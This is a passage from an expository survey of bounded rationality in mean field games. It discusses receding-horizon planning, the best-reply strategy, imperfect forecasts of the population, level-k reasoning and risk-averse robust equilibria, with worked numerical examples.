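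The value of $H$ also depends on the length of a time step. If a modeller splits each step in half, the payment arrives four steps after the investment, and agents with $H=2$ stop investing. To keep the same look-ahead, the modeller has to double $H$, for example from seven days to fourteen half-days.

### Plans that agents revise

Agents plan the last step of a window as if the game ended after it. By the time they reach that step, the window has moved forward, so they may not act as planned.

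In Cui and Koeppl's epidemic game, keeping one's distance has no benefit at the last step of a plan, so agents with $H=1$ always plan to go out at the next step. They keep their distance at the current step only if more than 61.7% of the population is infected. If they maximise exactly and 60% start infected, they go out twice, and the infected share rises to 62.2%. Then all susceptible agents keep their distance, and the share drops to 44%. They go out again until the share passes the threshold six steps later, and the cycle repeats. Agents who plan to the end are indifferent between the two actions for a long stretch.

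These waves occur within a single play of the game, and the agents are in exact equilibrium in every window. They are different from the oscillation of repeated best responses, where an algorithm fails to find an equilibrium.

With $H=2$, agents also mispredict the population. At $t=1$, 42% are infected. Agents go out and plan to go out again at $t=2$, so they expect 55% to be infected at $t=3$. But at $t=2$ the new window includes one more step in which an infection would reduce their reward, so all susceptible agents keep their distance, and 34% are infected at $t=3$.

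The forecast for the next step is always right, because everyone carries out the first action of the plan. Forecasts further ahead are right only if agents keep to their plans, and agents in this equilibrium don't foresee that they will replan. In that respect they are less sophisticated than the agents with changing preferences mentioned earlier, who play a kind of game against their later selves.

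Another difficulty is that the window at $t=4$ has more than one equilibrium. If all other susceptible agents go out, infection will soon be high, and an agent that protects itself now is likely to catch the disease anyway. If the others keep their distance, protection is worthwhile. The definition does not determine which equilibrium agents choose, and the choice changes the starting point of every later window.

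### Computing the chain

The sequential algorithm of Eich and colleagues solves the windows in order. It runs fixed point iteration or fictitious play on the first window until the policy settles, then uses the mean field after one step as the starting population for the second window, and so on. The parallel algorithm works on all windows at once. After each iteration, it updates each window's starting population from the current estimate for the window before it. The later windows begin with wrong starting populations, but they make progress while the earlier ones are still settling.

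The convergence theorem covers the sequential algorithm for entropy-regularised equilibria, with fictitious play in continuous learning time. It assumes monotone rewards and transitions that do not depend on the population. The first window is then an ordinary game, so by the theorem for ordinary games, its exploitability falls below any chosen $\varepsilon$ if learning continues long enough. The policy found there fixes the start of the second window, and the same argument applies to that window and each later one. Since there are finitely many windows, some learning time is long enough for all of them.

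Exploitability here is the sum of what an agent could gain in each window, counting only the rewards inside that window. In the investment game with $H=1$ and exact maximisation, exploitability is zero when nobody invests, although a lone investor would gain 2 over the whole game.

The speed test used the logit version of rock, paper, scissors, where moves to crowded states often fail, so the theorem does not apply. The game had $T=10$, $\alpha=1$ and $H=5$, which here includes the current step, so each window has five steps. Six windows are enough because agents can carry out the whole of the last plan. The sequential algorithm needed about 1,000 iterations for each window, or 6,000 in total, and the parallel algorithm needed little more than 1,000. But each parallel iteration updates all six windows, so the parallel algorithm does almost as much total work and is faster only on a computer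 that can update the windows simultaneously.

Six windows of five steps make thirty steps instead of ten, so either algorithm does about three times as much work in total if each window takes as many iterations as the full game would. But each window may be easier to solve, because small differences in the crowd have less time to grow. In the epidemic game, they can grow about eightfold over five steps and almost 900 million-fold over fifty. Even a short window can be hard to solve, since the games that Yardim and colleagues proved PPAD-complete have only two time steps and so fit into a window with $H=1$.

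In another experiment, Eich and colleagues varied $H$ in one of their random games with 100 states, again at $\alpha = 1$. The distance between the resulting policy and the logit equilibrium with full look-ahead grew as the look-ahead got shorter.

This need not hold in every game. Suppose that investors also receive a bill for 3 one step after their payment. Agents with $H=3$ see the bill and don't invest. Agents with $H=1$ don't invest either, because they see only the initial cost. Agents with $H=2$ see the payment but not the bill, and two thirds of them invest. Increasing $H$ from 1 to 2 therefore moves agents away from the full-horizon equilibrium. This effect is unlikely to dominate in a game whose rewards are random at every step.

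### Reacting to the crowd as it is

The main limit of receding-horizon equilibrium as a model of bounded rationality is that it still assumes very capable agents. Within each window, they know the rules and the starting population, correctly predict how everyone's current plans would change that population, and solve a full equilibrium problem. They also do this at every step instead of once. The equilibrium problem disappears only at $H=0$, because the current population is already fixed and each agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

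An older line of work in continuous time comes close to this extreme. Degond, Liu and Ringhofer (2012), in *A Nash equilibrium macroscopic closure for kinetic models coupled with Mean-Field Games*, proposed a model in which agents do not compute an optimal path. Each agent continually adjusts its decision in the direction in which its cost currently falls fastest, with some random noise. If the cost of decision $y$ is $\Phi_f(y)$ when the population's decisions have density $f$, the population is at rest when

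$$f(y) \propto \exp\!\left(-\Phi_f(y)/d\right),$$

where $d$ is the strength of the noise. This is the softmax rule with $d$ as the temperature, although the noise here disturbs the agents' movements and not their judgement.

The resting distribution is also an exact Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which the cost is $\Phi_f + d \ln f$. Noise spreads agents out as if they disliked crowds. In the beach game, people who don't mind crowds but drift toward the ice cream stall with noise of strength $d=1$ end up with the same densities as the people who dislike crowds.

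This behaviour became known as the best-reply strategy. Degond, Herty and Liu (2014), in *Meanfield games and model predictive control*, derived it by shrinking the planning window of a mean field game toward zero. Suppose an agent pays $h(x)$ per unit of time for being at $x$ in the current crowd, and $\tfrac{c}{2}v^2$ per unit of time for moving at speed $v$. Over a short window of length $\delta$, moving changes the position cost by about $\delta v h'(x)$ per unit of time. The agent therefore minimises

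$$\delta\,\tfrac{c}{2}v^2 + \delta\,\big(h(x) + \delta v h'(x)\big),$$

which gives $v = -\delta h'(x)/c$. As $\delta$ shrinks, the agent stops moving altogether. It has the same problem as the investors with $H=1$, since the effort comes now and most of the benefit comes after the window has closed. To avoid this, the derivation gives position $1/\delta$ times as much weight, and the best speed becomes $v = -h'(x)/c$.

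The result is much easier to compute than a mean field game because it has no backward equation for values, only the forward equation for the population. Degond and colleagues regard planning over a short but positive window as a compromise between this strategy and an "unrealistic" optimisation over the whole game.

Barker (2019), in *From mean field games to the best reply strategy*, extended the derivation to agents who move with random noise, and warned against treating the result as an approximate Nash equilibrium. The change of weights alters the game, and cutting time into windows introduces an error of order $\delta$ in each of the $T/\delta$ windows, so the total error does not vanish as the windows shrink.

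How far apart the two models can be is clear from an example that Barker, Degond and Wolfram (2019), in *Comparing the best reply strategy and mean field games*, solved exactly. Agents on a line pay $\beta x^2$ for being away from the centre, plus the logarithm of the local density, and random noise of size $\sigma$ disturbs their movement. In the long run both models give a normal distribution around the centre, with variances

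$$\frac{\sigma^4}{2\left(\sqrt{1 + 2\sigma^4\beta} - 1\right)} \ \text{(mean field game)}, \qquad \frac{2+\sigma^2}{4\beta} \ \text{(best reply)}.$$

As the noise goes to zero, the two variances approach the same value. When $\sigma = 1$ and the pull to the centre is strong ($\beta = 10$), the best-reply agents crowd together more, and their variance is 0.075 compared with 0.14. Barker and colleagues explain that these agents do not foresee the congestion their own movement toward the centre will cause.

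That explanation does not hold for every value of $\beta$. With a weak pull, $\beta = 0.1$, the variance is 5.2 for agents who plan ahead and 7.5 for best-reply agents. The order reverses at $\beta = \tfrac12 + 1/\sigma^2$. Best-reply agents probably spread out more under a weak pull because they react only to the gentle slope where they stand, while agents who plan ahead add up the small costs of staying far from the centre.

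### Pedestrians and replanning from observation

Barker applies the best-reply approach to pedestrians, starting from an existing mean field game of two groups in a crowd. People in this game avoid dense places and may mind the other group more than their own. The best-reply version needs two equations instead of four. To give walkers a reason to head for their destination, it has them count a small part of the final reward at every moment, as if the walk ended there. Barker argues from "lived experience" that people in a crowd react to the flow around them almost instantaneously and don't optimise against its distant future. The example includes no data on real pedestrians.

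*Model Predictive Mean Field Games for Controlling Multi-Agent Systems* (Inoue, Ito and colleagues, 2020), which is intended for vehicles and robots, uses replanning to correct for differences between the predicted and actual populations. In the equilibrium of Eich and colleagues, by contrast, each window starts from the population that the previous window predicted. This prediction matches the actual population when there are infinitely many agents and the model is correct, but not when there are few agents or the model is faulty. Inoue and colleagues therefore estimate the actual density at every step, by placing a narrow bump at each agent's position and adding up the bumps, and solve the game again from that estimate.

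In a simulation of 1,000 agents on a loop who wanted to keep a preferred speed and avoid crowds, the average cost was about 4% lower than when all agents kept the preferred speed and ignored one another. The method solves a game 1,000 times per run, but starting each solution from the previous forecast cut the average number of iterations per game from 6.3 to 1.0. Replanning also did better than following a single plan when there were few agents, or when the model was wrong about how strongly agents respond to control.

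Agents in all these simulations planned to the end of the run, so the results concern the value of observing the crowd, not the effect of planning only a few steps ahead. Observation also corrects only the starting point of each plan, so if the model is wrong, every new forecast repeats the model's error.

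## Agents who forecast the population imperfectly

Agents in a mean field Nash equilibrium know how the whole population will move. Even short-sighted agents who replan at every step predict everyone's next move correctly. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, meaning that agents forecast with the true probabilities of future events. A model can drop this assumption and still have agents who maximise. Moll and Ryzhik (2025), in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, study agents who maximise exactly and plan over the whole horizon but may forecast the population's behaviour incorrectly.

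### When the crowd's future is random

In most of the games so far, chance averages out over the population, so agents can work out the mean field in advance. Suppose instead that the weather in the epidemic game is mild or cold at each step, and that cold weather makes going out riskier for everyone. Over 50 steps there are $2^{50}$ possible sequences of weather, each with its own path of infection. An agent doesn't need to remember the whole sequence, because the current weather and infected share are enough to determine the probabilities of everything that follows. But its best action depends on both, so the infected share becomes part of the agent's planning problem.

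In general, let $z$ be the common shock. The value of being in state $x$ then depends on the whole mean field:

$$U_t(x,z,\mu) = \max_u \Big\{ r(x,u,z,\mu) + \mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{t+1}(x',z',\mu')\,\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the Master equation in discrete time. To find the next mean field $\mu'$, the agent has to apply the forward recursion to $\mu$. This requires knowing what all the other agents would do in every state, under every shock and for every possible mean field, and their policies come from solving the same equation.

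The equation is manageable with two states, as in the epidemic game, because $\mu$ is then a single number. But with ten states there are more than four trillion possible mean fields, even if shares are rounded to the nearest percent, so common shocks bring back a problem that the mean field approach had removed. Mathematicians have nicknamed the equation the "Monster equation".

### Agents who care about a few prices

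In many economic models, the population affects an agent only through a few quantities, such as prices. Moll and Ryzhik call this a low-dimensional coupling. In their main example, households differ in wealth and labour income and decide how much to consume. If $K$ is average wealth, $L$ average labour and $z$ the logarithm of productivity, the economy produces $e^z\sqrt{KL}$. The interest rate and the wage are what one more unit of wealth or labour would add to production:

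$$\text{interest rate} = \tfrac12 e^z\sqrt{L/K}, \qquad \text{wage} = \tfrac12 e^z\sqrt{K/L}.$$

Doubling average wealth lowers the interest rate by 29% and raises the wage by 41%. A household cares about other households' wealth only because it affects these two prices.

Tomorrow's average wealth depends on how today's wealth is distributed. Suppose households consume their first unit of wealth and save half of anything above it. If everyone has 1, nobody saves. If half have 0 and half have 2, average saving is 0.25. Average wealth and both prices are the same today in the two economies, but they will differ tomorrow. Today's prices are therefore not enough to work out the probabilities of tomorrow's prices, so a household with rational expectations has to follow the whole distribution just to forecast two prices. Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent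 Models*, gives the example of someone considering a mortgage, who would have to forecast how asset holdings will change across the entire economy.

Moll and Ryzhik instead give agents a perceived law of motion, a rule by which they believe that prices change. Let $w$ stand for the prices, since $p$ already stands for transition probabilities. The agent solves

$$\hat U_t(x,z,w) = \max_u \Big\{ r(x,u,z,w) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\,\hat U_{t+1}(x',z',w')\,\big]\Big\},$$

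where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the expectation under the perceived law. The distribution has disappeared from the agent's problem. With two prices and 50 possible values for each, there are 2,500 combinations to plan for.

At each step, agents observe current prices and choose their best action given their beliefs. The population distribution then moves according to the true transition probabilities, which produces new prices, and agents plan again. The computation needs no search for a fixed point, because an agent's values no longer depend on the other agents' policies. Economists call the outcome a temporary equilibrium, an idea from the 1930s. Agents respond optimally to beliefs that may be wrong, and supply equals demand in the current period. Moll and Ryzhik show that if the perceived law is the true one, forecasts made at different times agree, agents never revise their plans, and the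 equations become those of an ordinary mean field game.

With common shocks, this simplification depends on the low-dimensional coupling. The random games of Eich and colleagues have 100 states, and an agent's reward depends on how crowded its own state is. If common shocks hit such a game, agents with a wrong law of motion for the mean field would still need to include the mean field in their planning problem, so they would also solve a Master equation, but with the wrong probabilities.

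Suppose agents in the original epidemic game, without weather, plan to the end but always believe that the infected share $m$ will stay where it is. An infection lasts $10/3$ steps on average. Each step reduces reward by 1 but saves the 0.5 that the agent would otherwise have lost by distancing, so an infection reduces the total by $5/3$. Far from the end of the game, distancing is therefore worthwhile if $0.81m \times 5/3 > 0.5$, or when more than 37% are infected. If 60% start infected, all susceptible agents distance for two steps. Infection then repeats a cycle of about 29%, 37%, 26%, 34% and 42%, so the agents' forecast is wrong. In the Nash equilibrium, the same belief is correct during the long stretch in which both actions are equally good, because the population splits between them in a way that keeps infection at 37%.

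### Learning about prices

So far the perceived law has come from outside the model. Moll and Ryzhik also let agents learn it from past prices. In the simplest version, agents expect prices to stay at their past average:

$$\hat w_t = \frac{1}{t}\int_0^t w_s\,ds, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{d\hat w_t}{dt} = \frac{1}{t}\,(w_t - \hat w_t).$$

Each new observation moves the estimate toward the current price, but by less as data accumulate. Replacing the factor $1/t$ with a constant gives more weight to recent prices, and economists call the resulting rule adaptive expectations. In richer versions, agents believe that prices follow an equation such as $dw/dt = \theta_0 + \theta_1 w$ and keep re-estimating $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$.

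At every moment these agents plan as if their current estimate were final, although they will revise it later. The planning problems for different values of $\theta$ are independent, so an analyst has to solve only those for the estimates that occur. Agents could anticipate their own learning, but then $\theta$ would become part of their state. If agents hold different beliefs, the analyst tracks the joint distribution of states and beliefs.

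Moll and Ryzhik prove that these equations remain finite-dimensional, even with common shocks. Their paper focuses on formulating the model and contains no theorem on whether the beliefs converge or how far from the truth they end up.

Results for older models are partly encouraging. Moll describes a market from John Muth's 1961 paper introducing rational expectations. Producers choose their output before they know the price, so if they expect a high price, they produce more and the actual price is low. Suppose that the price deviates from normal by $-1.5$ times the deviation that producers expect, and that there are no other shocks. Then the only correct forecast is a deviation of zero. Producers who first expect a deviation of 1, and afterwards expect the latest price to continue, will forecast $-1.5$, then 2.25, then $-3.4$, with ever larger errors. If they instead expect the average of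 past prices, they will forecast $-1.5$, then 0.38, 0.06 and 0.02, approaching the rational expectation without solving any equation.

Economists have proved similar results for some more general models. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that agents can correct any initial error, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random fluctuations die out. The sequence $1/t$ satisfies both conditions, while a constant step satisfies only the first. Moll cautions that the results need strong assumptions and that learning can be slow. If a price has averaged 1 for 100 periods and then stays at 2, the average takes another 100 periods to reach 1.5, whereas an estimate updated with a constant step of 0.1 takes seven.

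Agents in the left-or-right game who respond to the average of past crowds are using fictitious play. The average settles at the equilibrium, but everyone still goes to the same side in any single round, which would be bad for a real population. With $b = 0.5$, agents eventually repeat a cycle of three rounds left and one round right, and their average reward is $-0.625$, compared with $-0.25$ at the Nash equilibrium. Their forecast matches the long-run average but is wrong in every round, because they all hold the same belief and so switch sides together. Agents with sufficiently varied beliefs would not all switch at once.

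Moll and Ryzhik also mention two reinforcement learning methods for games of this kind. In one, by Yang and others, agents know how their own state moves, learn from simulated prices, and base their actions on current prices alone. In the other, by Wibault and others, agents use the whole history of prices, which can help because it contains information about the distribution that current prices do not.

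### For and against rational expectations

Moll's main objection is that the assumption is implausible. If researchers with powerful computers struggle to solve the Master equation, it is hard to believe that households behave as if they had solved it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern made a similar complaint in 1935 about perfect foresight, which would require people to know how everyone else's actions affect prices. Moll and Ryzhik add that solving the Master equation is optimal only if everyone else solves it too. An agent that assumes everyone else forecasts correctly will itself forecast badly if they forecast poorly.

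Surveys also provide evidence against rational expectations. People disagree widely about future prices, whereas agents with rational expectations and the same information would all make the same forecast. Individuals tend to overreact to news about themselves, while the average forecast underreacts to news about the economy. Survey answers may be partly noise, though, particularly when people have never thought about the question. A final, practical objection is that economists often avoid the Master equation by assuming that the economy responds almost linearly to shocks, which makes their models unsuitable for studying financial crises.

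Before rational expectations, economic models of the 1960s had people forecast prices by a fixed rule that was systematically wrong about the prices the models produced. Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott objected in 1971 that such errors would be "persistent, costly to forecasters, and readily correctible". Rational expectations removes this inconsistency. It also leaves the modeller no freedom to choose beliefs. Thomas Sargent, another early proponent, has pointed out that there are infinitely many ways to be wrong but only one way to be correct, and the correct beliefs follow from the rest of the model.

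In the left-or-right game with $b=0.5$, for example, an agent goes left if it expects fewer than 75% of the others to do so. A modeller can make any share of agents go left, from 0% to 100%, by choosing what fraction of them hold such a forecast. Because the model can fit any outcome, it explains nothing unless something else restricts the agents' beliefs.

Measuring beliefs in a survey does not fully solve the problem. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly between 60% and 80%. Three quarters of agents then expect less than 75% and go left, which matches the Nash equilibrium. Now the bonus rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes going left worthwhile as long as no more than 80% of agents do so. If forecasts stay the same, everyone goes left, whereas the Nash share rises only to 80%. Real agents would notice the crowding and revise their forecasts. This is a version of the Lucas critique, the argument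 that a model cannot predict the effects of a new policy if it ignores how the policy changes people's expectations.

Moll accepts much of this and proposes that any replacement should make agents' problems easier to solve, agree with the evidence on how people form expectations, and tie beliefs to what happens in the model. Beliefs should be approximately right in familiar and stable conditions, and they should respond to policy changes in all conditions.

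The first requirement excludes several well-known models of biased forecasts, which start from the rational forecast and distort it, for instance by exaggerating recent news or by shrinking every predicted change toward zero. At least in their standard form, these models require agents to solve the Master equation to get the rational forecast. In a 1998 method by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, agents forecast prices from a few summary figures such as average wealth. This is much easier to compute, but Moll knows of no evidence that people forecast interest rates this way, and he prefers a variant in which they forecast prices directly.

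These requirements narrow the choice of theory but do not settle it, and Moll writes that he does not know the solution to the challenge he poses. To apply "approximately right", a modeller must decide how to measure errors and how large an error to tolerate. Moll suggests measuring errors by how much they reduce people's welfare. In the left-or-right game, allowing agents to lose at most 0.03 on average would admit any share between 70% and 77%. That range is narrow, but it depends on the tolerance the modeller chose, and in a game with several equilibria even a small tolerance could admit very different outcomes.

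### Level-k reasoning and cognitive hierarchies

Past data are of little help in a new situation. People may then try to reason through what others will do, and stop after a few steps. Level-k models of this reasoning came out of experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995. Players guess a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. Level 0 players choose at random, so their average is 50. Level 1 players respond to that with 33, and level 2 players respond to level 1 with 22. As the level rises, the guesses approach zero, which is the Nash equilibrium. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) finds the same kind of convergence in a model of competing firms.

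In the left-or-right game, behavior does not converge as the level increases. With $b=0.5$, level 1 agents expect an even split, so they all go left. Level 2 agents expect everyone on the left and go right. Level 3 agents expect everyone on the right and go left, and the pattern continues. Repeated best responses oscillate in the same way, but here the oscillation occurs in the agents' reasoning rather than over time.

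*Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2020) proves that if a strategy in a two-player game recurs two levels of reasoning later, it forms an equilibrium with the strategy from the level in between. For example, two drivers who dislike sharing a road can settle on one taking the left road and the other taking the right. Such a recurrence is not enough for a mean field equilibrium, because the population's strategy must be a response to the population's own behavior.

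Real populations presumably contain several levels, so the outcome is intermediate even though each level makes an all-or-nothing choice. If 75% of agents are at level 1 and 25% at level 2, 75% go left. This is the Nash equilibrium share, even though level 1 expected 50% and level 2 expected 100%. The match depends on this particular bonus, because the same agents make the same choices for any $b$ between 0 and 1, while the equilibrium share varies from 50% to 100%.

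In a cognitive hierarchy, agents also believe that everyone else reasons less deeply than they do, but they allow for a mixture of lower levels. In the usual version, they know the true relative numbers of agents at those levels. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) traces this idea to a 2004 paper. The table compares the two models for one population, showing the share of agents each level expects to be on the left side and the side that level chooses.

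| Level | Share of agents | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | coin toss | coin toss |
| 1 | 30% | expects 50%, goes left | expects 50%, goes left |
| 2 | 20% | expects 100%, goes right | expects 71%, goes left |
| 3 | 10% | expects 0%, goes left | expects 78%, goes right |
| **Total going left** | | **60%** | **70%** |

The cognitive hierarchy comes closer to 75% because each level responds to an average over all lower levels, much as agents in fictitious play respond to an average of past rounds. Under level-k, the level 2 agents receive $-0.4$ on the right, while agents on the left receive $-0.1$, so thinking beyond level 1 makes them worse off. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) notes more generally that a level-k agent can do badly against anyone who is not at level $k-1$.

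Both models leave the modeller considerable freedom in specifying agents' beliefs. If level 1 agents expected 80% on the left instead of 50%, every choice in the level-k column above level 0 would reverse. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) separates what level 0 players do from what the others believe they do, because the two can differ. From level 3 upward, an agent also needs beliefs about what level 2 agents believe. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) studies what follows from minimal restrictions on beliefs that capture the idea common to level-k models. If agents may hold any belief about the mixture of levels below them, a level 2 agent in the left-or-right game may expect anything from 50% to 100% on the left, so either side can be its best choice.

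In *The Architecture of Illusion*, Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026) propose a model between the two, in which agents use the people in their own network to judge how deeply others reason. This sample may be unrepresentative, so agents can misjudge the population even when they have some evidence about it.

Adding random error makes behavior at each level less extreme. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) uses the quantal level-k model, in which agents at each level choose with error and expect the level below to do the same. With softmax choice at $\alpha = 1$, the shares going left at levels 1, 2 and 3 are 62%, 56% and 59%, and the share approaches the quantal response equilibrium value of 58% at higher levels. Below $\alpha \approx 0.47$, the shares no longer converge as the level rises, and plain iteration of the softened loop fails in the same way.

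### Levels of reasoning in longer games and in macroeconomics

Level-k reasoning extends directly to a mean field game with several steps. The analyst picks a level 0 policy, computes the mean field it would produce, and finds the best response to that mean field over the whole game, which is the level 1 policy. Each higher level repeats this with the policy from the level below. Computing $k$ levels takes $k$ rounds of fixed point iteration, and the method gives a prediction even if the iteration would not converge.

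Once the game is under way, a level 2 agent who expected 100% of the others on the left and sees 60% there learns that its view of them was wrong. The original models cover a single decision and do not specify what the agent should then believe. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* credits Lin and Palfrey with extending the cognitive hierarchy to games with several moves.

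The macroeconomic models that Moll and Ryzhik discuss are mean field games, and a closely related model already uses level-k reasoning. *Monetary Policy, Bounded Rationality, and Incomplete Markets* (Farhi and Werning, 2019) studies what happens when a central bank changes interest rates or promises to do so later. Standard models predict that a promise about rates several years ahead has an implausibly strong effect today, which economists call the forward guidance puzzle. Farhi and Werning change such a model so that households face uninsurable income risk, sometimes hit a borrowing limit, and reason at level k about how others will respond.

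Borrowing limits or level-k thinking alone change the effect of monetary policy little or not at all, but together they weaken it considerably, and more so for promises of distant rate cuts. A rate cut makes borrowing cheaper, so households spend more, and their spending raises other people's incomes, which leads to more spending. Households that may hit a borrowing limit respond less to a distant cut itself but more to extra income, and these two changes largely offset each other when households forecast correctly. If these households are also level-k thinkers, they foresee only part of the extra income, so it offsets little of their weaker response to the cut.

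Moll lists this model among recent examples of temporary equilibrium, since its households optimise given beliefs that may be wrong. The model also avoids the problem of models that distort a rational forecast, because a level-k household can form its beliefs without knowing that forecast.

### Simple models that confirm themselves

Another approach lets agents use a simplified model of their environment but requires the model to fit what they observe. In an empirical-evidence equilibrium, each agent receives a signal, such as a price or level of congestion, and has a model of how that signal behaves. *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling* (2026) gives two conditions: each agent's strategy is optimal given its model, and the model matches the long-run frequencies of the signals that everyone's strategies produce. Agents do not need to know the rules of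 the game or the other agents' strategies.

Suppose agents play the left-or-right game every day, with a bonus of 1 on odd days and 0 on even days. They learn the bonus only after choosing, and they track averages but have not noticed the alternation. They therefore expect a bonus of 0.5, and 75% of them go left every day. The bonus does average 0.5 and the share on the left is 75%, so the averages they track match their model. The average payoff is $-0.25$ on both sides, so no agent sees a reason to change.

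A single agent who noticed the pattern could raise its average reward by 0.25, to 0, by going left on odd days and right on even days. But if everyone noticed, all agents would go left on odd days and split evenly on even days, and the average reward would again be $-0.25$. Agents who use the simple model therefore do worse than a lone better-informed agent would, but no worse than they would if all of them understood their environment.

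The example depends on a pattern over time. In finite games without such a pattern, empirical-evidence equilibria are the same as Nash equilibria, according to *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*. In games that develop over time, agents can use models of differing sophistication. One agent may record only how often each signal occurs, while another records how often each signal follows a given previous signal. The IEEE CSS talk abstract *Exploring Bounded Rationality in Game Theory* states that an equilibrium exists for every such combination of agents. One reason for the concept, according to *Empirical evidence equilibria in stochastic games*, is that the planning problems behind standard equilibria can be prohibitively complex.

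The stationary equilibrium in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2011) is closely related. Each player assumes that the distribution of the other players stays at its long-run average. This can be exactly true in a very large population without common shocks. Common shocks keep the distribution moving, so the belief is then correct on average but wrong most of the time, like the agents' view of the bonus.

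This is also the most that learning can achieve in the models Moll has in mind. Agents' models of prices have to leave out the distribution that drives those prices in order to keep the planning problem small, so no amount of data can lead agents to rational expectations. Learning may instead settle at a restricted perceptions equilibrium, where agents use whichever model fits best among the limited kind they consider.

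Wrong beliefs can also survive because nobody tests them. Suppose everyone in the left-or-right game with $b = 0.5$ believes that the right side is blocked and that going there would yield $-2$. They all go left and receive $-0.5$, as they expected. A single agent going right would actually receive 0, but nobody finds out. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs agree with everything that agents observe but can be wrong about events that rarely or never happen. It lasts only as long as all agents maximise exactly. If some of them occasionally go right by mistake and learn from what they receive there, the belief will not survive.

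## Agents unsure of the starting population

Agents who know the rules of a game perfectly can still forecast the population badly if they are wrong about where it starts. For instance, a health agency may have published a poor estimate of how many people are infected. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality*, by Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), studies agents who know several possible starting distributions but not which one is real. These agents choose with random error and dislike policies that do badly under some of those distributions.

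### A policy for the wrong start

Agents who know the initial distribution $\mu_0$ can work out the mean field in advance, so their policies do not need to respond to the population. If the population starts from a different distribution, the same policy produces a different mean field, and agents who cannot observe the population cannot adjust.

Suppose agents in Cui and Koeppl's epidemic game are told that nobody is infected. They then have nothing to avoid, so their equilibrium policy is to go out at every step. If 10% are actually infected, infection climbs to about 63% and stays there. Agents lose 0.63 per step on average, while a susceptible agent that always kept its distance would lose 0.5.

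One solution is a master policy, which takes the current population as an input and is an equilibrium policy from every starting distribution. *Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies* (2021) introduced a deep learning method for finding one. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) points out that the input can have many dimensions and that the policy has to work well for any population. Agents also have to observe the population, which Jeloka and colleagues think takes too many resources in many applications, or is impossible because of privacy or communication constraints.

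Agents could instead maximise their average reward over the possible starts. But if there is no infection with probability 0.99 and a small outbreak with probability 0.01, the outbreak has a weight of only 0.01 in the average, however much harm it would do.

### An imagined adversary

A convex risk measure $\rho$ assigns a number to a random reward $X$, with higher numbers for worse prospects. It has three properties:

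- If $X$ is never higher than $Y$, then $\rho(X) \ge \rho(Y)$.
- Adding a certain amount $m$ to the reward lowers the risk by $m$.
- For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, $\rho(\lambda X + (1-\lambda)Y) \le \lambda\rho(X) + (1-\lambda)\rho(Y)$, so combining two gambles is never riskier than the average of the two.

The expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[-X]$, satisfies all three, so risk neutrality is a special case. A theorem that Föllmer and Schied published in 2002 gives every such measure on finitely many outcomes the same form:

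$$\rho(X) = \max_p \big\{\mathbb{E}_p[-X] - D(p)\big\}.$$

We can picture an adversary who chooses the probabilities $p$ to maximize the agent's expected loss minus a penalty $D(p)$ for distorting them.

Let $w_k$ be the true probability of start $k$, and $V_k$ the agent's expected reward from it. A common penalty is the relative entropy of the distorted odds with respect to the true ones, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, divided by a number $\tau$. The higher $\tau$ is, the less the adversary pays and the more cautious the agent becomes. To find the adversary's best choice, let $Z = \sum_k w_k e^{-\tau V_k}$ and $\hat p_k = w_k e^{-\tau V_k}/Z$. Then

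$$-\sum_k p_k V_k - \frac1\tau \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{w_k} = \frac1\tau \log Z - \frac1\tau \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{\hat p_k}.$$

The last sum is a relative entropy, as in the derivation of softmax from an entropy bonus, so the adversary chooses $p = \hat p$, and the risk is

$$\frac1\tau \log \sum_k w_k\, e^{-\tau V_k}.$$

Here the adversary makes the soft choice, and it favours bad outcomes.

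Suppose an outbreak has probability 0.01 and reduces an agent's total reward by 20, so the expected loss is 0.2. At $\tau = 0.2$ the risk is 2.15, and the adversary raises the probability of an outbreak to 36%. At $\tau = 1$ the risk is 15.4, and it approaches 20 as $\tau$ grows. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) notes that this measure does not scale in proportion to the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes an agent behave as if $\tau$ were ten times as high, so a modeller who changes the units has to convert $\tau$ as well as $\alpha$.

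### Cautious players in finite games

The equilibrium concept comes from games with finitely many players. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, give each player $i$ the cost

$$\max_p \Big\{-\sum_{a,b} \pi_i(a)\, R_i(a,b)\, p(b) - \frac{1}{\tau_i} D_i(p, \pi_{-i})\Big\} + \alpha_i\, \nu_i(\pi_i),$$

where $R_i(a,b)$ is the player's reward when it plays $a$ and the others play $b$. The adversary distorts the odds of the others' moves, $\pi_{-i}$. The function $\nu_i$ is strictly convex and makes choices noisy, as negative entropy does. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, every player minimises this cost given what the others do.

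Players are not averse to the randomness of their own choices. If they were, an equilibrium might not exist. They can use that randomness as a hedge. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a coin has the same expected reward whatever the opponent does, so the adversary cannot lower it.

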